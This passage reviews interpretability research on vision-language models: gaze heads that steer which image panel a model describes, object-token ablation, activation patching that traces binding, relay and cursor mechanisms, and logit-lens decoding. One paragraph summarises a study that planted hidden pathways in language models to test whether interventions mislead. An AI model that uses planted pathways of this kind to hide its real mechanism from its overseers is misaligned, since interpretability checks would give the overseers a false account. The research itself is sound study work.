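In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads whose attention moves to whatever the model is describing. They used strips of six comic panels in a row, which make it clear which region each question is about. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language backbone has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in total.

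For each strip, they asked what was happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on. Each time, they recorded how much attention every head gave to each panel from the last token of the prompt. Averaged over 500 strips, this gives a 6 × 6 matrix A for each head, with a row for the panel in the question and a column for the panel attended to. The gaze score is the mean of the diagonal:

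gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ A(k, k)

A head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on the panel the question is about scores 0.6. A head that always puts 0.6 on the first panel and none on the others attends to the correct panel for only one question in six, so it scores 0.1. Because the score uses raw attention, a head that puts little attention on the image scores close to zero, even if that attention always goes to the correct panel.

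Most heads scored below 0.05, while a few scored above 0.5. Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads "gaze heads", and most of these are in layers 20 to 28. In a separate experiment, they computed the average change in the residual stream when a prompt began with an instruction to read the comic in reverse. Adding this change to a normal run made the model count panels from the right, but only when they added it in these same layers.

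When the model described a whole strip, the gaze heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. It moved from right to left when the prompt asked for the panels in reverse. A set of 100 other heads did not show this pattern.

### Forcing the heads onto another panel

To test whether the attention matters, Gandikota and Bau changed the scores that enter each gaze head's softmax. They added a bias δ to the scores of image tokens in a target panel, subtracted δ from the scores of all other image tokens, and left the text tokens' scores unchanged.

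Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the target panel, 0.2 to the other panels and 0.6 to the text. With δ = 1, the target's share rises to 0.45 and the other panels' share falls to 0.06. With δ = 10, the target gets more than 99.9%. The main experiments used δ = 10,000, so the gaze heads practically stopped attending to the text as well as to the other panels.

The test used 500 new strips, each with a question about the main event in the whole strip. Targeting each panel in turn gave 3,000 answers, and Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, picked the panel that each answer matched best. Unusable answers counted as wrong. For one strip, the normal answer was that a dog goes on a camping adventure. With the gaze heads forced onto the third panel, the answer was that a crab is playing with a dog.

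Redirecting the 100 gaze heads made the model answer about the target panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Redirecting 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave a rate of 14.6%. Redirecting all 1,152 heads gave 0.9% because the model wrote nonsense, as would be expected if every head had lost access to the question.

The 83.1% is the best result from several settings tried on the same strips. Accuracy was 45.3% with 10 heads and 73.0% with 200, and it ranged from 64.7% to 83.1% across five wordings of the question. It was 33.2% with a bias of δ = 1 and 79.8% with δ = 10, and the size of the bias mattered less once it was large.

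The random control's success rate also depends on which heads are eligible. When Gandikota and Bau drew the random heads from the lower half of the heads instead of from layers 20 to 35, redirection succeeded 38.6% of the time, more than twice the chance rate. The gaze heads still did far better, but other heads can evidently redirect the answer too.

### Switching during generation, and photographs

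The researchers also changed the target every 50 tokens while the model wrote a 300-token narration. The rank correlation between the scheduled order and the order in which the model described the panels was 0.87. In some runs, the model still numbered the panels 1, 2, 3 while describing them in the scheduled order.

A second judgement, made without knowledge of the schedule, gave a lower correlation of 0.59. This figure is safer, and it still shows a clear effect. By the same judgement, 71.1% of the segments matched the scheduled panel. With random heads, 16.4% matched, and the usual left-to-right order barely changed.

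Gaze heads found using comics can also steer a model's answers about photographs. Gandikota and Bau forced these heads to attend to the box around one object in a COCO image, then asked the model for the main object in "this part of the image". Across 23,452 objects, the model named the target 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected random heads instead. With random heads, the rate was 36.6% for large objects, probably because a model often names a large object anyway. With gaze heads, the rate fell to 61.7% for small objects, even though the test excluded about four-fifths of them because their boxes covered too few image tokens.

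### Different ways to choose the heads

Gandikota and Bau applied the same intervention to two other sets of heads. Image heads, which come from a method for reducing hallucinations, give unusually high attention to the image for their layer. Localization heads combine high attention to the image with a compact attention map. Neither definition requires the attention to move when the question changes. The table shows how often each set redirected Qwen3-VL-8B's answer to the target panel.

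| Number of heads | Gaze heads (%) | Image heads (%) | Localization heads (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

Only 13 heads are in the top 100 of all three sets. Three random sets of 100 would share about one, so the criteria agree to some extent. The gaze set shares 43 heads with the image set and 26 with the localization set. There is almost no agreement on the top ten heads, where any two sets share only one.

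The comparison favours gaze heads, because they were selected using questions about six-panel comics much like those in the test. The localization heads may also have been at a disadvantage because of how they were selected. Kang and colleagues measured how compact a head's attention was on each image separately, but Gandikota and Bau first averaged the attention maps over all the strips and all six questions. A head whose attention moved perfectly from panel to panel would look spread out in that average, so averaging first could rule out the heads that are best for steering.

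Another option is to choose heads by their effect on the answer instead of by their attention. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied questions where an image and an accompanying text support different answers. Qwen3-VL answered 85.4% of the questions correctly from the image alone, but gave the image's answer only 47.3% of the time when the text contradicted the image. For each head, they replaced its output with its output from an image-only run, then with its output from a text-only run. They kept the heads for which the first replacement moved the answer towards the image and the second moved it towards the text. Biasing these heads' attention steered answers towards either the image or the text, and ten examples were enough to find the heads.

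### Why LLaVA-1.5 redirects poorly

Gandikota and Bau repeated the comic test on other LMMs. For each model, the table gives the best result, the number of heads that produced it, and whether Gandikota and Bau describe the vision encoder as trained together with the language model or kept frozen.

| Model | Heads | Gaze heads (%) | Random heads (%) | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 | trained |
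| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 | trained |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 | trained |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 | trained |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 | frozen |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 | frozen |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 | frozen |

The results from Wahba and colleagues suggested that a head can locate an object well and still have little effect on what the model writes. This could reconcile LLaVA-1.5-13B's 39.0% with the earlier finding that three of its heads can locate the right object for 87.2% of the phrases in RefCOCO.

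The comic strips are also a poor fit for LLaVA-1.5. Its image processor would have cropped away about five of the six panels, so Gandikota and Bau squeezed each strip into a 336-pixel square, which left every panel 56 pixels wide. A model might fail to describe such a distorted panel even if it attends to the right place. The distortion can't fully explain LLaVA-1.5's worse results, though, because Ovis and InternVL3.5 received similarly squeezed strips and did much better.

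The result for InternVL3.5 is less clear than it looks in the table. Random heads redirected the model more often than gaze heads did, both with 25 heads (29.7% against 14.0%) and with 50 (40.7% against 36.0%). Gaze heads did better only in larger sets, so the score seems to rank this model's heads poorly.

Gandikota and Bau suggest that frozen encoders may explain the weak results. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match whole images with whole texts, so their patch vectors may be too diffuse for a small set of heads to pick out one panel. Training the encoder with the language model could make the vectors more distinct. Their best evidence comes from Bunny and Ovis, which use the same SigLIP encoder. Redirection peaked at 8.3% in Bunny, where the encoder is frozen, and at 68.7% in Ovis, where it is fine-tuned. But the models also differ in their language backbones and training, and strong steering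 often made Bunny refuse to answer. Gandikota and Bau present the idea as a hypothesis that only a controlled comparison could settle.

There are two reasons to doubt this. LLaVA-1.5's localization heads work well on ordinary photographs, so its frozen encoder must pass on much spatial information. LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, meanwhile, may not have been frozen. In a post about its ablation experiments, the LLaVA team (2024) describes a baseline with the same encoder design in which the second stage trains the full model, including the vision encoder. Gandikota and Bau may have tested a different version, but if theirs was trained the same way, it would be an example of poor redirection with a trained encoder.

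### Removing an object's tokens

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied where LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 get the information to draw a box around an object and to name it. They used COCO photographs with only one object of the queried kind. They paired each photograph with a copy that had the object erased and the background filled in, and kept only the cases where the model found the object in the original but not in the copy. This excludes objects that a model could guess from the scene.

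The first experiment, a token ablation, replaced the image tokens covering the object with an average image token before the input reached the language backbone. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) had earlier used the same kind of replacement and found that it damaged object identification more than replacing random tokens did.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the score for boxes, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The second is the percentage of objects the model named when it listed everything in the image.

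| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| Random 32% of the image | 30.4 / 55.4 | 39.9 / 62.5 | 66.9 / 82.6 |
| Object without its outer tokens | 31.7 / 55.3 | 43.7 / 65.5 | 72.4 / 81.9 |
| Whole object | 5.9 / 19.4 | 7.4 / 31.4 | 11.3 / 33.2 |

The object covered only about 8% of the image tokens in the LLaVA models, yet replacing those tokens hurt performance far more than replacing a random 32%. Both tasks therefore depend heavily on the object's tokens. The tokens along the object's edge seem to be enough for either task, since replacing only the interior changed little.

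Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the model treats an object's tokens as a container, so the predicted box depends on the area the tokens cover and not on their arrangement. When they copied object tokens into the surrounding patches, the predicted boxes grew to match. Shuffling the tokens within the object left LLaVA-1.5-7B's box score at 35.3% and lowered the 13B model's only from 47.0% to 45.2%. They describe the effect of shuffling as slight, but InternVL3.5's score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%. Token arrangement clearly affects that model's predictions, so their conclusion fits LLaVA-1.5 much better.

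### Blocking attention and restoring single heads

Token ablation shows that the object's tokens matter, but not which layers of the backbone use them. To find those layers, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used attention knockout. They stopped all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens in four consecutive layers, then moved the block to the next four.

Performance fell most in LLaVA-1.5 when attention was blocked in the early to middle layers, and in InternVL3.5 when it was blocked in the middle to later layers. Naming objects and drawing boxes around them depended on some of the same early layers, but drawing boxes also depended on later ones. This suggests that the models identify an object before working out its extent. Blocking attention to an object does not remove information that has already moved from it to other tokens, so a layer that seems unimportant may still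 use information about the object indirectly.

The third experiment, causal mediation, examined one head at a time. It used activation patching to copy a head's activations from a run on the original photograph into a run on the copy with the object erased. If P is the model's perplexity on the correct answer (lower means a better prediction), the mediation fraction is

MF = (P_erased − P_patched) / (P_erased − P_original)

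If perplexity is 5 without the object, 2 with it and 4 after copying one head, then MF is (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or one-third. A value near 1 means that copying one head reverses nearly all of the increase in perplexity caused by the missing object.

Most heads had values near zero. The important ones were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5. The ten most important heads for boxes and the ten most important for naming had only two in common in LLaVA-1.5 and one in InternVL3.5. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two groups as largely distinct, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's top 50 lists shared 20 heads, when chance would give about two.

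A restored head could be sufficient without being necessary, so they also removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. Box accuracy fell much faster when they removed high-MF heads than when they removed heads with an MF near zero. The near-zero heads are an easier comparison than random ones, because the researchers chose them for having little effect. Removing the heads for naming also greatly reduced box accuracy. This is consistent with the model identifying the object before locating it, although the same heads could instead supply information that both tasks need.

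A model may not need an accurate box to answer other questions about position. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran similar experiments on questions such as whether one object was to the left of another. Replacing one object's tokens with average tokens cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's box score for that object from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the relation only fell from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing random tokens instead gave 95.4%. The model may have used the other object's position in the frame, or the gap left by the average tokens. Blocking attention to the object's tokens in every layer reduced relation accuracy much more, so a rough location still seems to matter. LLaVA-1.5-7B adds little evidence because its accuracy was already near chance, at 24.8% with four options.

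### Whether the model takes the same route when left alone

Forcing a head to attend to a panel can change the answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Even the strongest gaze heads usually split their attention between the panel and other tokens, but the intervention puts almost all of it on the panel. Later layers may then receive combinations of vectors that don't occur in ordinary use.

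*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. The change can be harmless if later layers ignore it. It can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer in an unnatural way, which would make a wrong account of the mechanism look correct.

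*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this risk by adding hidden pathways to text-only language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. Liu and Chen then trained interventions to change a model's choice between "he" and "she". When the pathways were easy to detect in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the pathways.

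The problem seems rarer in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their natural range. The figure was about 30% in one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had barred the intervention from using the most obvious directions. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its natural range. The gaze-head bias was not trained to produce particular answers, so it is less likely to work through a hidden pathway, but it is so strong that a similar check is worthwhile.

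The gaze heads' movement during ordinary narration is only correlational evidence that the model uses them naturally. Steering shows that changing their attention can be enough to change the answer while the other heads still contribute. It doesn't show that the gaze heads are necessary or that they are the whole mechanism. Steering the image-head set redirected 69.0% of answers even though 57 of its 100 heads were not gaze heads, so other routes may exist. A more direct test would be to ask about a particular panel while blocking only the gaze heads from attending to it. If the model still described that panel correctly, it would have to be getting the information another way.

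## Copying activations between runs

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) stopped 32 gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the image just before the answer. The model still got 88.2% of questions right, so it must have another way to reach the answer. The researchers used activation patching to find out how the model normally does so.

These experiments, like those with erased objects, copy an internal activation from one run (the source) into another (the target). If the answer changes, the copied activation contained something that affects the answer, but it is usually unclear what. For example, if the model now says "dog" instead of "cat", the activation could have contained the word "dog", the dog's position, or a question about the dog.

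### An answer for every explanation

Gandikota and colleagues designed their images so that the new answer shows what the patch carried. Each image is a strip of four panels, and each panel has a shape with a letter inside. The prompt asks, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" and ends with "Answer:", so the next token is the letter. The two runs use the same four shapes in different orders, ask about different shapes and have no letters in common. This pair follows their rules:

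| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | circle, S | square, U | heart, V | star, W | heart |
| Target | star, F | heart, G | circle, H | square, K | star |

Without a patch, the source run answers V and the target run answers F. With a patch, the target run has five informative answers:

- **F:** the patch changed nothing.
- **V:** the patch carried the source's finished answer.
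- **H:** the patch carried a pointer to panel 3, where the source's answer was, and the target run took the letter from its own panel 3.
- **G:** the patch carried the source's request, so the target run answered for the heart in its own image.
- **K:** the patch carried the source's layout, in which the star is in panel 4.

H is especially useful because it shows that the source run must have supplied a location. The letter isn't in the source image, and the target's panel 3 contains neither a star nor a heart.

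The researchers ranked heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to include, and tested the chosen heads on 500 more. They kept only pairs where the model answered both questions correctly, and compared the chosen heads against a baseline of random heads from the same layers.

### From the word "star" to the letter

They first copied the whole residual-stream vector at the final colon, one layer at a time. Copying at any layer up to 20 of 36 nearly always left the target run's answer unchanged. Copying at layer 24 produced the pointer answer (H in the example) in 78.6% of cases, and copying at layer 30 or later produced the source run's letter in at least 95%. The last token therefore holds a location around layer 24 and a letter by layer 30.

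The model computes this location earlier, at the shape word in the question. Copying the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 at that word produced the pointer answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. Gandikota and colleagues call these "binding heads" because they link the requested shape to its place in the image.

Researchers can also copy a head's queries and keys separately. The table shows the results of doing this and of patching heads later in the chain. The letters refer to the example above.

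| Heads | Token | Copied from the source | Answer | Cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 query heads | shape word | queries | G (request) | 81.0 |
| 8 key heads | shape word | image keys | K (layout) | 83.1 |
| Both sets | shape word | queries and image keys | H (pointer) | 95.0 |
| 16 binding heads | shape word | outputs | H (pointer) | 85.9 |
| 16 relay heads | colon | values from the text | H (pointer) | 87.5 |
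| 32 gaze heads | colon | queries | H (pointer) | 74.0 |
| 32 gaze heads | colon | image values | S (source's letter in panel 1) | 93.7 |

The queries specify which shape to find, and the keys specify which shape is in each panel. Replacing the binding heads' image values with the source's left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases, so these heads pass on a location rather than the letter. The query patch gave a less clean result than the others, producing the pointer answer in 8.1% of cases, probably because some binding heads run after the model has started to work out the location.

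Relay heads then move the pointer from the question to the colon. To check that the steps form a chain, the researchers patched the binding heads in one run, then copied the relay heads' values from that run into an otherwise unchanged run. This alone produced the pointer answer in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the binding patch but restored the relay heads' original values, the model gave its original answer in 99.8% of cases.

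Finally, the gaze heads use the pointer to find the panel and retrieve its letter. Of these 32 heads, 23 are among the 100 gaze heads that Gandikota and Bau found by observing attention on comic strips. The 32 heads did better on both gaze-head tests in the table, where the comic-strip set scored 64.2% and 50.0%. But much of the gap on the second test came from the change of task. The 100 heads with the highest gaze scores on the letter task reached 93.4% on that test, about the same as the 32 heads chosen by patching.

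The alternative route runs through the tokens between the shape word and the colon, which also collect the letter from the image. Blocking both these tokens and the gaze heads from the image left only 2.6% of answers correct. Blocking the binding heads and two related heads from the image at the shape word still left 84.9% correct. Blocking the relay heads from the text left 7.8% correct, so of the three groups, only the relay heads are ones this model can't easily do without.

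The gaze heads seem to retrieve a shape's identity rather than a finished word. In another test, the model named coloured shapes in English, German, French or Chinese. The researchers copied the gaze heads' outputs from one run into another with a different image and language. In 82.0% of cases, the model then named the shape from the first run's image in the second run's language. A separate group of 16 heads controlled the language. When the images showed drawn objects such as animals instead of plain shapes, copying the same gaze heads' outputs transferred the object in only 9.8% of cases, so other kinds of content depend on other heads.

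### Keeping track of a list

If several panels contain a star, the model has to list all their letters and continue from the right place after each comma. It could do this by counting the letters written so far, or by tracking either which panels it has finished or its position along the strip.

Gandikota and colleagues built a case in which a count, a record of finished panels and a position would lead to different answers. In a strip of six panels, the source run had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The researchers copied the source run's vector at the last comma to the colon in a target run, which had written nothing and had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the vector held a count of two, the target run would skip two matching panels and answer from panel 3. If it held a record of panels 2 and 4, the target run would answer from panel 1, the first unfinished match. If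 it held a position, meaning "done up to panel 4", the target run would answer from panel 6.

In layers 13 to 18, the patch carried a count in 78% to 91% of cases. At layer 20, it carried a position, which the paper calls the cursor, in 98.4% of cases, while the answer that a record of finished panels would produce appeared in at most 1.2%.

The binding heads also set the cursor, by linking the letter just written to its panel. The researchers replaced these heads' keys with those from an image in which that letter was one panel further right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases, but never did so when they made the same change to random heads. When they blocked the comma from attending to the letter just written, the model wrote that letter again 67.8% of the time.

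The model evidently tracks its progress using the individual letters it has written as well as the cursor. When it had written the letter from the second matching panel and then the one from the first, a cursor at the first panel would have led back to the second, but the model went on to the third in 87.2% of lists. When the last comma couldn't attend to the second panel's letter, the model repeated that letter in 52.8% of lists.

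The cursor also works without images. When the researchers described the panels in words instead of showing the model a picture, a copied comma still made the target run skip a finished panel in 86% of cases, close to the 91.0% with images. The model may be applying a general method for continuing lists that its language backbone learned from text.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

In the panel task, the location passes through the question's tokens, while the gaze heads can take the letter directly from the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) examines which route other kinds of question use. The last token can get visual information from the image tokens (the direct route) or from the question's tokens after they have collected it (the text-mediated route).

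They paired images that require different answers to the same question. For left-and-right questions about photographs, the second image was the mirror image of the first. They measured the effect of a patch with a restoration score, which works like the mediation fraction of Schaumlöffel and colleagues but uses the probability of the source's answer instead of perplexity.

They also copied the activations of all the question's tokens at every layer. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question's tokens another, so the model's answer showed which it relied on. The first column of results gives the share of answers that followed the question's tokens. The next two show how accuracy changed when the researchers blocked attention along each route. All results are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

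| Task | Images | Followed question's tokens (%) | Image to last token blocked (points) | Image to question's tokens blocked (points) | Correct with noise image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation between two objects | drawn shapes | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100.0 |
| Position of one object | drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
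| Naming an object | natural | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9 |
| Relation between two objects | natural | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9 |
| Position of one object | natural | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8 |

Naming used the direct route, while relations used the text-mediated one. The position of a single object used the direct route when a shape stood alone on a white background, and the text-mediated route in natural scenes. Adding a list of possible answers to the prompt moved much of the information for naming onto the text-mediated route, but rewording the question made little difference.

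Binding may explain this pattern. The model doesn't need to search for a lone shape, but it does need to search a busy photograph to answer "Where is the dog?", and the binding heads match at the word that names the object. A list of possible answers also gives the model words to match against the image. Salazar and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may first have to find the object in a natural scene, but they didn't look for individual heads.

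The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers replaced the image with random noise and copied in only the question tokens' activations from a run with the real image. The model could still name most objects, although naming normally uses the direct route. The question tokens' activations therefore usually contain enough information to answer, and the model can use it when the direct route is unavailable.

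Because of this fallback, attention knockout can make a route look unused when it isn't. The paired images show that the model uses the direct route from the image to the last token, but blocking that route did almost no harm to naming because the model switched to another. Salazar and colleagues think this is why earlier studies disagreed about how visual information reaches the answer. Paired patching also has a weakness, because a model given two contradictory answers may not weigh the routes as it would when the answers agree.

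Salazar and colleagues left formatting tokens, such as those marking the start of the assistant's turn, out of both routes. Most of the tokens on the backup route in the panel task are formatting tokens, so some of the information that appears to travel directly may pass through them.

The other concerns LLaVA-1.5-7B, where patching gave broadly the same pattern, with naming on the direct route. But blocking the question's tokens from the image cut the model's accuracy at naming drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. This is hard to reconcile with a direct route that works independently of the question's tokens.

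### The choice of second image

Noise and a matched image can lead to different conclusions because a matched image gives the model a competing answer, while noise only removes the original evidence. Researchers can use noise to test whether the copied activation is sufficient by itself, even if the model normally relies on something else.

Early patching work on BLIP, a model that joins image and text through separate cross-attention layers, added random noise to the image's vectors. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) argued that this produces vectors unlike any the model encountered in training. They instead used pairs of real photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They copied activations from the puppy run into the goat run and measured how much the probability of "puppy" rose.

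Only the last MLP layer appeared to matter in tests with noise, while the early and middle layers appeared to matter in tests with matched photographs. Pairs made by repainting part of a photograph with Stable Diffusion gave much the same result as the matched photographs.

Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the matched pairs partly because the results agree with those from changing words in the prompt and with earlier research on language models. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the middle layers are the right answer, because images and text may not give similar patterns. A better reason to prefer the pairs is that two natural images keep the model closer to its normal operation. The pairs still aren't perfectly controlled, because their backgrounds can differ.

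They also found heads with large effects across several tasks. One such head in BLIP linked words to the objects they named. In LLaVA-1.5, the heads that mattered for both images and text mostly spread attention away from a few dominant patches, and didn't pick out objects. This fits Wahba and colleagues' finding that the heads that locate objects best often aren't the ones that influence the output most.

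### When the image contradicts memory

Researchers can also keep the same image and change the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The question "What color is this strawberry?" is about the image, while "What color is a strawberry usually?" calls for memorized knowledge.

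The five LMMs usually answered the first question correctly. On the second, they scored above 90% when the strawberry was red but only 17.7% to 55.7% when it was blue, because they often reported the colour in the picture. This is the opposite of the banana example, where the answer came from the language prior.

Lietzow and colleagues copied last-token activations between the two questions. They classified 2.5% to 4.8% of heads as having an unusually strong effect. These include "promoting" heads, which help transfer the copied answer and make up only 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads, and some "suppressing" heads, which work against it.

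Setting the promoting heads' outputs to zero tested whether those heads were necessary. The middle columns of the table show how many answers changed. The last two columns show the results of the same test on heads found instead by keeping the question fixed and changing the object's colour.

| Model | Promoting heads | Memory answers changed (%) | Visual answers changed (%) | Memory, heads found by changing the image (%) | Visual, heads found by changing the image (%) |
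|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

They conclude that models use the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with memory. Removing the suppressing heads changed at most 19.2% of memory answers, so the promoting heads have a special role. But the suppressing heads are an easy comparison, and removing the same number of random heads from the same layers would be a stronger test.

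The main result may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers selected these heads by comparing "this" with "usually", so the heads may mainly convey which question the user asked. A model that lost this information might treat both questions as questions about the picture, which would change the memory answers but not the visual ones. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose an experiment that varies the question and the image together.

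The last two columns make the asymmetry less convincing. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads found by changing the image mattered much more for visual answers than for memory answers, so visual answers also depend on particular heads, at least in some models. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even the largest of these effects, 40.6%, is smaller than any effect on memory answers in the main experiment. This supports only a difference in degree between the two kinds of answers.

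The heads don't seem to be specific to colour. The same procedure found most of the same promoting heads on images that were odd in other ways, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Removing the promoting heads found with these images changed 38% to 59% of memory answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable images.

### How much depends on the chosen answers

All these experiments restrict what counts as an answer. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only the images on which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 of 467 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 212 for the 7B version. The results are therefore more informative about how models succeed in overriding the image than about the many cases where they fail.

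In the noise experiment, Salazar and colleagues scored the drawn-shape position task by choosing the most probable of four allowed words, and accuracy was 100%. Without this restriction, the model's top answer in 399 of 400 cases was "center", which was never the correct answer. The copied tokens still contained enough information to rank the correct position above the other three, but the model needed the restriction to answer correctly.

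Gandikota and colleagues also selected the letters in the panel task, leaving out Q, O, I, L and J because the model confused some letters, for example reading Q as O. With the full alphabet, when the model gave a letter that wasn't in the image, the gaze heads attended to the correct panel 97.6% of the time. In those cases the model had found the right panel but misread the letter, much as Zhang and colleagues found with small text.

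### Other models and real photographs

The researchers found binding, relay and gaze heads in Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but the heads' importance varied with model size. Blocking the relay heads left only 3.0% of answers correct in the smallest model but didn't affect any answers in the largest. The cursor was clear in the 8B and 32B models, but in the 2B model the position answer never exceeded 22%.

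For other model families, they copied whole residual-stream vectors instead of searching for heads. The table shows the best layer for each test. A model that has lost the pointer picks a panel at random, so chance is 25% in the pointer columns. A dash means the model couldn't reliably do the list task.

| Model | Pointer at the colon (%) | Pointer at the shape word (%) | Cursor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
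| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0 | 42.5 | 99 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 84.0 | 69.5 | – |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.5 | 68.0 | 94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30.5 | 32.0 | 86 |
| Pixtral-12B | 68.0 | 79.0 | 89 |
| Idefics3-8B | 38.5 | 31.0 | – |

The cursor appeared in every model that could write the lists. Gemma-3 and Idefics3 showed little sign of a pointer in any single token, though they may spread it over several.

Copying the binding heads' outputs in Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on other layouts. It produced the pointer answer in 97.5% of cases with shapes scattered over a blank canvas and in 96.7% with shapes drawn over photographs. The rate fell to 53.3% for a two-sentence question that continued after the shape word. It recovered to 87.0% in a follow-up test when the researchers also patched the heads' outputs at the later words, so the same heads were acting at more tokens.

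The evidence is weaker for questions about real photographs, which are a harder test. Gandikota and colleagues asked questions about COCO images, such as "What animals are in this image?" When they blocked the comma from attending to the object just named, the model named it again in 79.6% of lists. This shows that the model uses its own text to keep track of what it has named. For the binding heads, they report only attention, which favoured the object just named in 85.5% of lists, compared with 69.4% for random heads.

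It is also unclear what a cursor would track in a photograph. The model named the larger of two objects first in 70.8% of pairs, but the left one first in only 53.1%, so a cursor meaning "done up to here" can't mark a simple left-to-right position.

Hiding the next object didn't let the researchers test how the model chose it, because 70% of lists stayed the same even when no text token could attend to that object's region. They attribute this to the vision encoder, which spreads information about an object to distant image tokens when no panel borders separate the contents. However, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that replacing an object's own tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 usually stopped the model from naming it, so the amount of spreading may differ between models.

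## Turning activations into words, features and circuits

Activation patching could distinguish a location from a letter because the researchers had built images in which each possibility led to a different answer. Ordinary photographs don't come with a list of possibilities to test. Translating a vector directly into something a person can read would be more convenient. Researchers have tried to do this with words from the model's vocabulary, learned dictionaries of features, and graphs that link those features.

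### Reading image tokens as words

The logit lens, which TAM and WISH also use, applies the language backbone's output matrix W_U to a vector h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax( W_U h )

The reading of h is the word with the highest probability. When h belongs to an image token, we have no strong reason to expect a sensible word, because LLaVA-1.5's training loss doesn't include predictions at image positions.

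The logit lens can decode image patches into sensible words, but not reliably. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* applied it to 170 COCO photographs with large objects. In each photograph's best layer, usually around layer 26 of 33, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the name of its class. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%.

Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these figures, but requiring the exact class name lowers them. For example, some patches on a patterned sweater decoded to "swe" and "diam", apparently the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond", which is more specific than a class name.

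The word a patch decodes to can also be misleading. In a picture of apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, as if they stored the count. Replacing those tokens with average ones didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the same places. They probably came from the language backbone's processing rather than from the patches.

The logit lens compares every layer with the output vocabulary, but only the late layers use that format. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compares image tokens with the vectors that the language model forms for words in real sentences.

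1. Run 2.99 million short captions through the language model alone, and store word vectors from eight of its layers.
2. Take an image token's vector from any layer of the LMM and compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector.
3. Return the five closest words, each with the caption it came from.

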